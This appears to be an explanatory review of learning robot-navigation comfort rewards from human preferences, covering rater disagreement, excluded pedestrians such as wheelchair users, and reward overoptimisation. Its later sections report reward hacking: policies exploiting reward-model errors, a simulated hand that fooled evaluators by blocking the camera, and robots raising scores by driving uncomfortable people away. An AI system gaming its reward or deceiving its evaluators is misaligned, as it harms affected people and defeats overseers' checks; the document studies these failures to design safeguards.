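| 1: turning back | −3 | 9 | 12 − (−3 + 9) = 6 |
| 2: going through | −5 | 17 | 12 − (−5 + 17) = 0 |

If people compare summed reward, 88% of them will choose clip 1, but if they compare regret, more than 99% will choose clip 2. Most people who know where the robot is going would presumably choose clip 2, since turning back only postpones the encounter. A program based on summed reward can fit that choice only by giving the steps in clip 2 a higher total. It may assign the extra reward to the robot's progress, which would do little harm, or to passing close to a person.

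The two assumptions also give different results when a robot is lucky. If a robot speeds around a blind corner and happens to meet nobody, the clip has a good summed reward, but its regret is high if slowing down would have been the better decision.

Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2026), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tried to make people's choices fit a formula, whereas other researchers have tried to find the formula that best describes those choices. Participants learned the rules and point values of a delivery game on a grid, then compared pairs of paths. Since the researchers had set the points, they could calculate each path's summed reward and regret and see which of these two measures the answers followed.

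| What the researchers changed | People per group | Shift towards summed reward | Shift towards regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displayed each path's summed reward or regret | 39–43 | Significant | Significant |
| Taught people to calculate it | 10 | Significant | Significant |
| Taught it in one game, then asked about another | 10 | Significant | None |
| Changed the question | 9 | Small but significant | Small, not significant |

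A designer can display the hidden quantities only if they already know the true reward, and then they don't need to learn it. Training people is more practical, but it takes effort. The team suspects that learning to calculate regret and then learning a second game tired people out.

The easiest approach is to change the question. The control group was asked "Which path do you prefer?", while the others were asked to choose the path with "better immediate outcomes" or the one that "reflects better decision-making". The effects were hard to control. In a version of the game with random events, the team wrote a question to move people towards a third assumption, based on expected outcomes. It had no significant effect in that direction, but it moved people significantly towards the regret assumption.

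Answers that fitted the formula better did not always produce a better reward. In most tests, the learned reward led to near-optimal play more often than the control group's did. But when people learned to compare summed reward in the original game, their answers produced worse rewards even though they fitted the formula better. The team attributes this to the difficulty of identifying the true reward from such comparisons.

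Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues aim to change how people express their preferences without changing the preferences themselves. They could check this because they used a game in which everybody had learned the same point values. People who judge a robot in a corridor have no point values to go by, so it would be hard to tell whether training them had clarified their opinions or replaced them.

Regret may also suit some raters better than others. A user who sent the robot on an errand can judge whether it took a sensible route, but a bystander usually does not know where it is going and can judge only what happens nearby.

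### When 80 people like a close pass and 20 fear it

People would want different things even if the method of asking them were perfect. Suppose 100 people rate three ways for a robot to pass them, on a scale from 0 to 1. Eighty like a brisk, close pass, and 20 find it frightening.

| Type of pass | Score from each of the 80 | Score from each of the 20 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close and brisk | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.74 |
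| Medium | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.76 |
| Wide and slow | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.72 |

If the robot can pass only close or wide, the close pass has the higher average score, 0.74 to 0.72. A policy trained on this score will pass all 100 people closely, including the 20 who would prefer more room, because that earns the higher reward each time. The 20 cannot prevent this by giving lower scores, because even if they all gave the close pass a 0, its average would fall only to 0.72, a tie.

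If a medium pass is possible, it has the highest average score, so averaging can find a compromise. Pairwise comparisons would still favour the close pass, because 80 of the 100 people prefer it to either alternative. The comparisons would be the same whether the other 20 were terrified or slightly annoyed. A designer who wanted the best result for the worse-off group would choose the wide pass, which nobody scores below 0.7. The same 100 opinions can therefore justify any of the three robots, depending on which rule the designer chooses.

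A model could avoid some of this conflict if its inputs showed which group a person belonged to. If the 20 all walked with sticks, for example, and the robot could detect the sticks, it could learn to give those people more room. If their fear had no visible sign, the model would still average their responses with everyone else's.

A small panel may also miss a minority completely. Ten people judged clips for FAPL. If a fifth of a large population fears close passes, ten people chosen at random will include nobody from that group 11% of the time. If the group makes up only 2% of the population, this will happen 82% of the time. A larger panel helps only if the researchers keep the dissenters, and a filter like SN26's may remove them.

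### People whom the ratings leave out

Han, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Co-designing Accessible Public Robots*, interviewed 15 people with mobility disabilities, including 12 wheelchair users, about delivery robots on pavements. Their answers show how stopping to let somebody pass can seem polite to most raters and still cause trouble. Three participants pointed out that the robot might stop exactly where their wheelchair needed to go. Steering around it takes physical effort and precision, especially in a manual wheelchair.

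All 15 also worried about kerb ramps, which they need. A robot waiting on a ramp may keep its distance from everyone and still leave a wheelchair user stuck in the road. This had already happened to a wheelchair user who studies such robots. After she described the incident online, the company briefly withdrew the robot, and some people accused her of whining. SN26 has no input for ramps, so it could not learn to keep them clear even from wheelchair users' ratings.

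Ten of the 15 participants feared being trapped or forced off the pavement. One explained that a wheelchair can sink into wet grass. Fourteen reacted badly to a picture of several robots in a line, a situation that ratings of a single robot cannot cover. The group did not agree on everything. Small robots seemed less frightening than large ones but easier to overlook.

The interviews relied mainly on videos, pictures and imagined encounters, so they show what people expect to go wrong but not how often it does. But most training data for comfort models also come from people watching recordings, and few of those people rely on ramps.

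Blind people cannot take part in such studies if every question is a video. The participants in the headset study all had normal or corrected vision. In *I was Confused by It; It was Confused by Me* (2022), Bhat and Zhao studied people with visual impairments as users and bystanders of mobile robots, and found problems with accessibility, safety and privacy. According to Han and colleagues, those participants described the robots as dangerous, unfamiliar moving obstacles because their behaviour was hard to predict. Sighted raters might give a wide, quiet pass a high score even if it gave a blind pedestrian no information about the robot. Nine of the people with mobility disabilities also wanted robots to announce themselves, which a reward based on movement alone would not encourage.

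Robots may help blind pedestrians in other ways. WDBO describes a partnership in which robots from the delivery company Coco pass the locations of obstacles to a navigation app for blind and low-vision users. This is useful, but it doesn't make the robots' own movements easier to predict.

The blog Failure First lists a 2016 incident in which a security robot in California knocked down a 16-month-old child and ran over the child's foot. There is less evidence about children than about adults. The raters in the headset study and PREDILECT were adults, and a toddler cannot fill in a questionnaire. Researchers could watch how children react or ask their parents, but a parent's view of a safe distance does not measure how much a machine at eye level frightens a child.

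Cultural differences are also hard to study from existing data. Han and colleagues review field studies from a shopping mall in Japan, a European railway station and snowy pavements in Estonia, but these involved different robots and situations, so any differences might not be due to culture. Pooling raters from several countries would not solve this. If half expect people to keep left and half expect them to keep right, a model without country as an input will score both sides equally, and the robot may pass on the wrong side in any of those countries.

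### What happens on real pavements

Participants in early city pilots covered by Streetsblog SF (2022) reported no significant conflicts between robots and pedestrians. Larco, quoted in the article, suggested this might be because each city had fewer than ten robots and some routes had very few people. In *Sharing the Sidewalk*, Weinberg, Dwyer and colleagues observed how pedestrians and robots interacted in a Pittsburgh pilot. Robots that got stuck sometimes blocked part of the pavement, and some dogs barked or lunged at the robots.

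Using more robots creates problems that can't be seen in any single robot's path. A runner's video in ABC7 Chicago's *Delivery robots clog Chicago sidewalk* (2026) shows several Coco robots together blocking a pavement in Chicago in September 2026. The magazine Policy Options warns that wider use in Canada could turn occasional incidents into a regular problem for pedestrians, cyclists and wheelchair users.

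News reports cannot show how common such incidents are, and accounts of them may conflict. The Chicago Tribune (2026) reports on a man who needed stitches and said he had tripped over a robot on his way to a bus. A representative of Serve, the robot's operator, said the man had walked away without visible marks, although the company later processed a claim for him. According to CBS News Chicago, the city requires companies to report injuries. Such a requirement would miss a wheelchair user who had to turn back, or someone who was only frightened by a robot.

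Some bystanders object to a robot's presence, however well it drives. *78-Year-Old Woman Hauled Off In Handcuffs After Blocking Delivery Robot* (Wilkins, 2026) reports the arrest of a retired professor who was protesting against the delivery robots in her neighbourhood. People cannot express that objection by choosing between two paths. The headset study required a choice, and PREDILECT's "none" option meant only that the rater had no preference between the clips.

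### Robots that adjust to what people ask for

One reply to the problem of averages is that a robot does not need a single fixed compromise. *SoGuDiff* (2026) notes that the established way to avoid one is multi-objective reinforcement learning, which trains a policy to follow different weights for different goals. In de Heuvel, Sethuraman and Bennewitz's *Learning Adaptive Multi-Objective Robot Navigation with Demonstrations* (2024), the reward at each step is

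reward = baseline + w₁ × distance + w₂ × efficiency + w₃ × demonstrated style

The baseline term covers progress and collisions and has a fixed weight. The other three terms are penalties between 0 and −10, and their weights add up to 1. During training, the program varies these weights and gives them to the policy as an input, so the trained robot can adjust its behaviour immediately when the weights are changed, without retraining.

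The distance penalty is 3.46 at 1 m from a person and zero beyond 2 m, while the efficiency penalty is 10 at every step. With weights of 0.8 for distance and 0.2 for efficiency, the total penalty is 4.77 for a step at 1 m and 2 for a step beyond 2 m, so the robot should replace ten close steps with a detour of up to 23 distant ones. Swapping the weights changes the totals to 8.69 and 8, and the robot should then not add even one step to avoid the ten close ones.

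In simulation, the policy reached its goal in every test run without a collision. With all the adjustable weight on distance, its closest approach to the person averaged 1.18 m, compared with 0.64 m for a policy trained only on the baseline. It kept this distance partly by driving closer to obstacles. The policy also adapted its behaviour on two physical robots. But each scene had a single, stationary person, a program produced the demonstrations, and nobody rated the results.

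People's comparisons can be used to set the weights. Choi and colleagues first trained a policy with seven adjustable settings, including its top speed and the penalty for getting too close to a collision. Five staff members then made 100 comparisons of simulated robots in a café, and a program used these to choose the settings. The same five people preferred the result to random settings in 27 of 30 simulated tests and 28 of 30 tests with videos of a real robot. Beating random settings is a weak test, but the method used only 100 comparisons, and the judgements made in simulation carried over to the real café.

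However, before they started, the five had discussed what a good café robot should do. The program combined their answers into one group of settings, which was again a compromise, although the robot could have suited each of them separately.

*Interpreting Context-Aware Human Preferences for Multi-Objective Robot Navigation* (Sethuraman, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that lets people state their preferences in ordinary language. One model describes the scene from the robot's camera, another turns the request into a written rule, and a third converts the stored rules into weights for the robot's navigation objectives. When the team asked for more distance from people, the robot's average distance rose from 1.01 to 1.25 m in an office, from 1.42 to 2.01 m in a kitchen and from 0.94 to 1.23 m in a supermarket, over five runs each. In a separate study, 24 people rated the written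 rules favourably but did not see the robot act on them.

This works best for a user, who meets the robot repeatedly and can correct it if it misunderstands. The three language steps together took about 19 seconds. In that time, a pedestrian walking at 1.3 m/s covers about 25 m, so the encounter would be over before the robot adjusted. Faster models would shorten the delay, but a stranger would also need to know that the robot accepts requests and to repeat the request to every new robot.

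The system also deletes an old rule when a new one contradicts it. That makes sense when one person changes their mind at home, but in a hospital, a hurried doctor could cancel the extra space that a frail patient had asked for. Sethuraman and colleagues recognise that conflicting requests are a problem and suggest asking the user what to do, but the user may not be the person affected. For example, a customer who wants lunch sooner has a reason to ask the robot to hurry, even though people on the pavement have to put up with it passing close to them.

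Several people interviewed by Han and colleagues wanted a voice command or a button to make a robot leave the pavement. Such controls would give strangers some influence, although not everyone could use them in time. Designers could also protect strangers by giving their personal space a minimum weight that no user can lower, as the multi-objective policy does for collisions. They would still have to decide whether that minimum should suit the 80 people who like a close pass or the 20 who fear it, because the robot will usually not know which group the next person belongs to.

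## What happens when a policy optimises predicted approval

A policy trained to maximise a comfort model's score will favour movements that the model scores too highly, even if designers have settled whose opinions count. The same problem arises without training a policy, when someone picks the highest-scoring path from a list.

### Picking the highest score

If a policy chooses the highest-scoring of 100 paths that people would rate equally, it chooses the one whose score has the largest positive error. Suppose the comfort model's errors on these paths are independent and follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.073, the square root of the mean squared error that Bachiller-Burgos and colleagues report for SN26 on its control questions. The largest of 100 draws from a bell curve lies, on average, 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, so the model would overrate the chosen path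 by an average of 2.51 × 0.073, or about 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1.

The excess grows slowly with the number of candidate paths. It averages 0.11 for the best of 10 paths, 0.24 for the best of 1,000 and 0.28 for the best of 10,000.

Real paths differ in quality, so choosing the top score usually does some good. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, work out how much. If true quality and error both follow bell curves, and the errors average zero, then

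expected true score = average + (predicted score − average) × V / (V + E)

where V is the variance of true quality and E the variance of the error. If true quality has a standard deviation of 0.10, the fraction is 0.65. The best of 100 paths then has a predicted score about 0.31 above average, and its true score is about 0.20 above average. The designer gets a good path with an exaggerated score.

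The fraction shrinks as the paths become more alike. Once a policy has stopped colliding and getting lost, the true quality of its paths might vary by only 0.03. The fraction then falls to 0.14, and the score mostly rewards error.

Under these assumptions, harder selection wastes effort but does not lower the true score, because a higher predicted score still means a higher true score on average. But Gao and his co-authors found that true scores eventually fell, so errors in a real reward model must do more harm than independent draws from a bell curve would.

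### Why training does more damage

Reinforcement learning makes high-scoring movements more common, then searches for new variations that score higher, and repeats this many thousands of times. If the model overestimates people's approval of a movement in one corridor, it will probably do the same in the next, so the policy can receive the same inflated reward on every trip.

Training also leads the policy to movements unlike those in the data. None of the robots in SN26's recordings drove faster than 2 m/s, and the only objects around them were chairs, shelves, tables, lights and plants. The figure of 0.073 applies to the model's errors under those conditions. The errors could be several times larger for a robot that drives at 3 m/s or waits behind a door, and training will favour movements whose approval the model overestimates. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a 2026 statistical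 review, notes that a good fit to preference data does not guarantee good results when a policy is trained to maximise the model's predictions.

Gao and his co-authors measured this in language models. Collecting enough human judgements would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. They trained smaller reward models, the proxies, on its choices between pairs of answers. They then optimised language models against the proxies and scored the results with the large model, calling its score the gold reward. The gold reward rose at first and later fell while the proxy's score kept rising, a pattern known as overoptimisation.

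The team tried two methods. Best-of-n sampling generates n answers and keeps the one that the proxy scores highest, and reinforcement learning changes the language model itself. These formulas fitted the gold reward:

R = d(α − βd) for best-of-n sampling

R = d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning

Here α and β are constants fitted to each proxy, and d is the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far the new policy's behaviour differs from the starting policy's. The first formula peaks at d = α/2β and returns to zero at d = α/β, so doubling d from its best value removes the whole gain.

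When proxies were trained on more comparisons, gold rewards were higher and fell less. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies barely beat chance at predicting new ones. The raters in the FAPL experiment made 1,500 comparisons, but the threshold does not apply there, because a reward model for a robot described by a few positions and angles has much less to learn than one for written answers.

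Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how much improvement a given number of comparisons can support. They proved that the gain in true reward cannot exceed

σ√(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where σ is the spread of true quality, K is the permitted KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons and p is the share of all possible answers that suit a given question. With p at 1, going from 1,500 comparisons to 150,000 raises the limit set by the data by only about a quarter. It also follows that K should grow no faster than the logarithm of M. Beyond that point, further departure from the starting policy brings no gain and risks overoptimisation. In tests with 600 to 300,000 comparisons, again with a large model in place of people, the best achievable gold reward followed the square root of log M closely.

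This result may be too pessimistic for robots, because the proof assumes that the quality of each answer is independent of every other, so comparing two answers gives no information about the rest. A comfort model that has learned that people dislike one close pass can apply this to other close passes. But the result suggests that collecting more ratings of the same kind is a slow way to make a reward safe to optimise.

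### Learning the wrong cause

A reward model can predict judgements accurately for the wrong reasons. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022), Tien, He and colleagues studied this with simulated robot arms. They had a program make 52,326 comparisons based on a known true reward, trained a reward model on the comparisons, and used that model to train a policy.

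| Task | Reward model's accuracy on new pairs | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a target | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feed a person | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratch an itch | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

In the feeding task, nearly all the recordings showed the spoon approaching the mouth from the front. In these recordings, the gap between spoon and mouth always had the same sign, and a smaller gap meant a better score. The reward model learned to reward a lower signed value instead of a smaller distance. Both fall as the spoon nears the mouth, but past the mouth the distance grows while the signed value keeps falling, so the policy learned to move the spoon towards the back of the person's head. In the reaching task, high speed happened to coincide with high reward in the data, and the arm learned to fold up and spin.

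The policies had optimised their learned reward. In all three tasks, the bad policy scored higher on it than the good one, by 277 to 124 in the feeding task. The reward models' accuracy on new pairs also did little to predict which would produce bad policies, since some with 99.5% accuracy led to worse policies than others with 98.5%.

*Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) cites a video game in which the coin was always at the right-hand end during training. Agents trained by reinforcement learning learned to run right, whether or not the coin was there. A comfort model could make a similar mistake. If the considerate robots in its training recordings usually slowed down near people, it might reward slowness itself, and a policy could then earn a high score by creeping along in front of someone who wants to get past.

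Missing information in the reward model makes this worse. When Tien and colleagues hid the food from the reward model, the policy brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled what was on it, and succeeded in only 4% of runs. A policy trained on the true reward succeeded in 99% of runs, even though it could not observe the food either. So it is more important for the reward model to have the relevant information than for the policy to have it. The reward model only has to run during training, so designers can use a simulator to give it the exact position of a kerb ramp or the direction a pedestrian is looking, even if the finished robot's sensors cannot detect these.

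### A robot arm and the wrong drawer

Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CriticHack*, also used a robot arm, both simulated and real, and trained it to open the middle drawer of a cabinet. The reward came from Robometer, a general-purpose model that estimates from camera images whether a robot has done what it was told. For comparison, they trained other policies on the simulator's record of whether the middle drawer had opened. The table gives success rates and the share of runs in which the robot failed at its task and opened the wrong drawer.

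| Reward | Success, simulated / real | Wrong drawer, simulated / real |
|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 17% / 11% | 14% / 8% |
| Robometer | 27% / 18% | 25% / 24% |
| True completion | 31% / 20% | 16% / 10% |
| Corrected Robometer | 31% / 18% | 16% / 11% |

Training on Robometer raised both successes and wrong-drawer failures, so the success rate alone would not have shown the problem. Robometer barely distinguished between these two outcomes. It had still passed the usual test before training, separating successes from failures well overall, because in most failures the arm achieved very little, which made them easier to recognise.

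Luo and colleagues explain the result with a formula for the best policy under a penalty on KL divergence. The new share of each kind of run is proportional to

old share × exp(score / β)

where a smaller β means harder optimisation. Under gentle optimisation, a kind of run becomes more common if its average score is above the average of the runs it can replace. Wrong-drawer runs scored 0.61 on average, successes 0.64 and all runs together 0.32. Wrong drawers therefore became more common even though Robometer scored them slightly below successes.

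The same arithmetic applies to a robot in a hospital corridor. Suppose it passes people considerately in 20% of its trips, startles somebody by overtaking in another 20%, and gets stuck in the remaining 60%. A comfort model trained on overhead views, which don't show whether people look startled, might score these outcomes 0.70, 0.65 and 0.20. After optimisation with β at 0.2, their shares become 49%, 38% and 12%. The robot now arrives in 88% of trips instead of 40%, and its average score rises sharply, but it startles people nearly twice as often.

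Designers can use this rule to test a reward model before training a policy on it. They run the starting policy, have someone label the undesirable runs, score all the runs with the reward model and check whether the undesirable ones score above average. In the arm experiments, the test took 120 to 512 runs, compared with 5,040 for a single training run, and correctly predicted the outcome in all nine studies. For a comfort model, the labels should come from people who were in the corridor. The test detects only faults that the starting policy already commits and that someone has thought to label.

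### Errors that a navigation policy could exploit

There is little direct evidence that navigation policies overoptimise comfort models. Tien and colleagues mention anecdotal reports of unintended behaviour after preference learning in simple robot navigation tasks. A search program used the causal model of followers' ratings, which new raters checked, to choose movements. One movement took the robot towards a wall because the model had no input for walls. The program was not a trained policy, but the example shows that optimisation can choose a bad movement when the model lacks a relevant input.

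None of the training experiments that used people's judgements compared predicted scores with new human ratings as training went on, so none could have detected predicted scores continuing to rise after human ratings began to fall. SocNavGym evaluated its policy largely by the score it had trained the policy to improve, so a policy that exploited errors in that score would have appeared successful.

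The claim that policies will exploit comfort models is therefore an inference from robot arms, games and language models, but a strong one, because the mechanism requires only an imperfect model and a policy free to search. An obvious place to look for such exploitation is in SN26's inputs, which include counts of people within 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 m. A policy might learn to keep the robot just outside one of these distances, much as a handcrafted threshold can lead a robot to settle at 0.2 m.

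### People who yield, leave or stop reacting

A policy can also raise its score by changing who is around it. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) repeats a well-known example of a cleaning robot that is rewarded for seeing no mess and so might close its cameras. A robot rewarded for seeing no discomfort could similarly make uncomfortable people go elsewhere.

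In the previous section's example, 80 people liked a close pass and 20 feared it, for an average score of 0.74. If the 20 start using another corridor, the average among those who remain is 0.90. The robot's score has risen although it drives as before and a fifth of the people have lost the use of the corridor. If the designers then retrain the comfort model on new ratings from that corridor, it will predict that everybody likes close passes.

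Yielding by pedestrians has the same effect within a single encounter. When a pedestrian steps into a doorway to let the robot by, the gap between them stays wide and the robot arrives early, so a reward based on distance and progress is high. A policy can easily learn to rely on this in simulation if the simulated people always give way, which is why the FAPL team made its robot invisible to them.

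People may also stop reacting to the robot. Someone who flinched at it in the first week may walk past it calmly in the tenth, either because they have learned that it is harmless or because complaining achieved nothing. The two cases are hard to tell apart on camera. In the first case the person really is more comfortable, and a designer would be wrong to train the robot as if nothing had changed.

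The risk from yielding in simulation follows from how such simulators work. It is an inference that real people will leave or become resigned, and that training will reinforce whatever drives them away. Testing it would take weeks of observation in one building, while the trials of learned rewards described above were short sessions with volunteers.

Designers can partly address this by measuring the effort that the robot imposes on people. In the simulations by Tung and colleagues, the true reward gives a weight of −0.20 to how far the robot makes pedestrians deviate, twice the size of the weight on the closest distance. Measuring deviation can identify people who swerve, but not those who never enter the corridor. To detect this avoidance, designers would need to count the people using the corridor before the robot arrives and keep counting afterwards. They would also need to keep asking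 the original raters, including any who now avoid the robot. Counts also change for other reasons, such as a new entrance, so it would help to compare them with counts from a similar corridor without a robot.

### Lights, faces and gestures

If a reward depends on people's approval of the robot as a whole, the robot may be able to raise its reward without driving any better. For example, it could show a friendly face or bow as it cuts somebody off. SNGNN and SN26 have no inputs for such signals, so a policy trained on them could not raise its reward this way. A policy could exploit a reward that depends on smiles, spoken replies or camera images of the robot.

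Gankhuyag, Talay and colleagues (2024), in *Facial Features Integration in Last Mile Delivery Robots*, tested how people respond to a face on a delivery robot. They drove the robot by remote control along a busy path on a university campus in Linz and recorded the reactions of 799 pedestrians. The robot had a printed happy face on some runs, an angry one on others, and no face on the rest. Among the people who reacted, the odds of a smile were about 72% lower without a face than with the happy one. One passer-by called the angry face "So cute!", and it was as effective as the happy face at drawing smiles, so a policy trained to maximise smiles could learn to display an angry face.

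The study did not measure trust or the risk of the robot's path. In *Do Robots Need Body Language?*, Cohen, Bharath and colleagues (2026) did ask about trust. They showed 210 people online videos of a four-legged robot about to turn, start moving, pass someone or meet a pedestrian at a crossing. Within each situation, the robot's path stayed the same while its signals changed. Participants predicted what the robot would do next and rated from 1 to 7 how far they would trust it to move safely around people.

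| Signal | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| None | 14% |
| Body movement | 44% |
| Lights | 58% |
| Speech | 82% |
| Text | 88% |

The signals clearly helped people predict the robot, but their effect on trust was not statistically significant. Average trust rose from about 4.5 without signals to just over 5 with text or speech, and body movement did not raise it at all. When two signals contradicted each other, trust fell only slightly. This is mildly worrying, because a reward based on trust might hardly penalise a robot that indicates left and turns right. However, people watching a video risk nothing if they guess wrong, and they might judge such a robot more severely on a pavement.

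The printed faces show that people can respond more warmly to a robot because of its appearance, with no improvement in its driving. It is an inference that a policy would learn to exploit this in navigation, and another that people would then accept a dangerous path. The trust results give little support to the second inference.

Robots should still be allowed to signal, because a pedestrian who knows that the robot is about to turn left is safer. The corrected version of Robometer suggests a way to keep signals from affecting the comfort score. After each simulated run, Luo and colleagues put every object that the instruction had not named back in its original place, produced the images again and scored those, so the arm could gain nothing by opening the wrong drawer. A designer of a mobile robot could likewise remove the face and lights from a simulated recording before the comfort model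 scores it, so that only the path counts. Useful signals would then need a separate reward, such as how often people correctly predict the robot's next move.

### Keeping collisions out of the learned reward

SocNavGym uses a learned model to score comfort but sets the collision penalty by hand. A large enough penalty prevents errors in the comfort score from making a certain collision worthwhile. If each path's score lies between 0 and 1, a penalty of 2 is enough. But an error that raises a path's score by 0.18, as in the example of the 100 paths, can still offset an additional 9% chance of a collision, since 0.09 × 2 = 0.18. With a penalty of 20, the same error can offset only 0.9%, but a penalty that large may also make the robot stop whenever anyone comes near.

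A separate program that overrides the policy and brakes before a collision does not depend on these weights. It has its own drawbacks, as participants in the FAPL trial found when the robot kept stopping abruptly. Neither approach deals with harms that involve no contact, such as frightening someone or blocking a ramp, and those harms are the main reason to learn a comfort model.

### Penalising uncertainty

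Designers can train several comfort models on different samples of the ratings and distrust the score where they disagree. One common formula is

reward = average score − k × standard deviation of the scores

Five models might score an ordinary pass at 0.68, 0.69, 0.70, 0.71 and 0.72, and a strange looping approach at 0.50, 0.60, 0.85, 0.90 and 0.95. The loop has the higher average, 0.76 compared with 0.70. If the reward is the average minus k standard deviations, with k set to 1, the ordinary pass gets 0.69 and the loop 0.58, so the reward no longer favours the loop.

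Differences between reward models' predictions can also show which movements people should judge next. Christiano and colleagues used three reward models and chose the pairs of clips for which the models' predictions differed most. In some tasks, this made training worse than choosing pairs at random.

The penalty for disagreement between models fails when they all make the same mistake. If every rater watched from above, five models trained on their ratings will agree that overtaking is harmless. They will also agree if none has an input for ramps. Aouad and colleagues cite research on language models that found combining reward models reduces the exploitation of errors but does not eliminate it.

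### Staying close to a trusted policy

Another safeguard is to subtract from the reward a penalty for departing from a policy that already behaves acceptably. This can be essential. In the delivery-robot study that used operators' interventions as training data, the adjusted policy became worse than the original without the penalty. But the penalty limits improvements as well as harmful changes.

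In the hospital example above, the rise in startling passes from 20% to 38% corresponds to a KL divergence of 0.50, which is less than the divergence of about 0.64 from generating four paths and keeping the best-scoring one. A KL limit tight enough to prevent the additional startling passes would also prevent most of the improvement in arrivals.

The experiments support this. Gao and his co-authors found that a KL penalty worked like early stopping and did not raise the gold reward achieved at a given divergence, though they warn that this may depend on their settings. In the drawer experiment, failures increased with divergence at every stage, so a tighter limit only delayed them. Tien and colleagues got the worst result. They estimated the divergence with a pretrained network, and the policy learned to exploit that network too and performed even worse than before.

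### Asking people again

Designers can also have people judge the trained policy, add those judgements to the data and train again. Christiano and colleagues concluded from their Pong experiment that people should keep giving feedback throughout training. Detecting a large error in the model's predictions takes few ratings. A single rating typically differs from SN26's prediction by about 0.21, mostly because raters differ. If the model overrated a new policy by 0.18 on average, about a dozen ratings of different paths by different people would have an 80% chance of revealing the error at the usual level of significance. Detecting an average error of 0.05 would take about 140 ratings.

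Correcting a reward model is harder than detecting its errors. Tien and colleagues collected new comparisons from the latest policy and retrained both the reward model and the policy 50 times, but performance stayed poor. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes one reason, using a simulated robot that should visit tomato plants but also gets a mistaken reward at a sprinkler. The first policy goes straight to the sprinkler. Feedback on that behaviour corrects the reward around the sprinkler, but the next policy still never visits the tomatoes in the other half of the garden, so the model gets no feedback showing that they are valuable. Similarly, if a navigation policy had learned to wait in doorways, raters would see many examples of waiting but none of the robot passing people considerately.

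Retraining can also make a reward model forget what it learned earlier. *FLoRA* (2025) warns that this can happen when the model is fitted too closely to one part of the robot's experience. Mixing old judgements with the new ones should help, as should showing raters some movements that the current policy would not choose.

None of this works if the policy has fooled the people judging it. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a blog post about the same research as the Pong experiment, describes a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object. The hand instead learned to move between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be holding the object. The evaluators approved, and the reward model learned their approval correctly. More judgements from the same camera would have reinforced the behaviour. The team solved the problem by adding thick white lines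 to the scene so that people could judge depth.

An overhead video does not capture, for example, noise or the moment when a pedestrian notices the robot. Raters who see only that view could approve of a frightening robot in every round of training. At least some of the judgements collected across those rounds should therefore come from people who have walked past the robot.

### A measure that training never touches

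The last safeguard is to keep one measure out of training and use it only to test the result. It could be any of the types Francis and colleagues distinguish: surveys, sensor measurements, handcrafted formulas or learned metrics. One example is the FAPL team's measure of time spent within 0.3 m of a person. *No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026), a survey of about 150 ways of judging robot behaviour, found that the fewer resources a judgement takes, and the earlier and more often it is made, the less a high score tends to show about the task. A held-back measure can take more time and resources because designers need it only to test finished policies.

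The second measure's errors must be independent of the first's. SN26 would be a weak check on a policy trained with SNGNN, since both learned from people looking at robots from above. The second measure must also count the right thing. In the drawer experiment, the success rate came straight from the simulator, so no policy could have faked it, but it rose while the robot opened more wrong drawers. A hospital might count how many people stop, turn back or complain, and ask a sample of those who met the robot whether it startled them.

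A held-back test becomes less reliable the more designers use it to choose between policies. If they train ten versions of a policy and release the one that does best on the test, they are again picking the highest score, which is likely to be too high by chance. If the ten are equally good and the test's errors have a standard deviation of 0.073, the winner's score will be about 0.11 too high on average. To find out how good the released policy is, they would need new raters in a building that wasn't used to make the choice.
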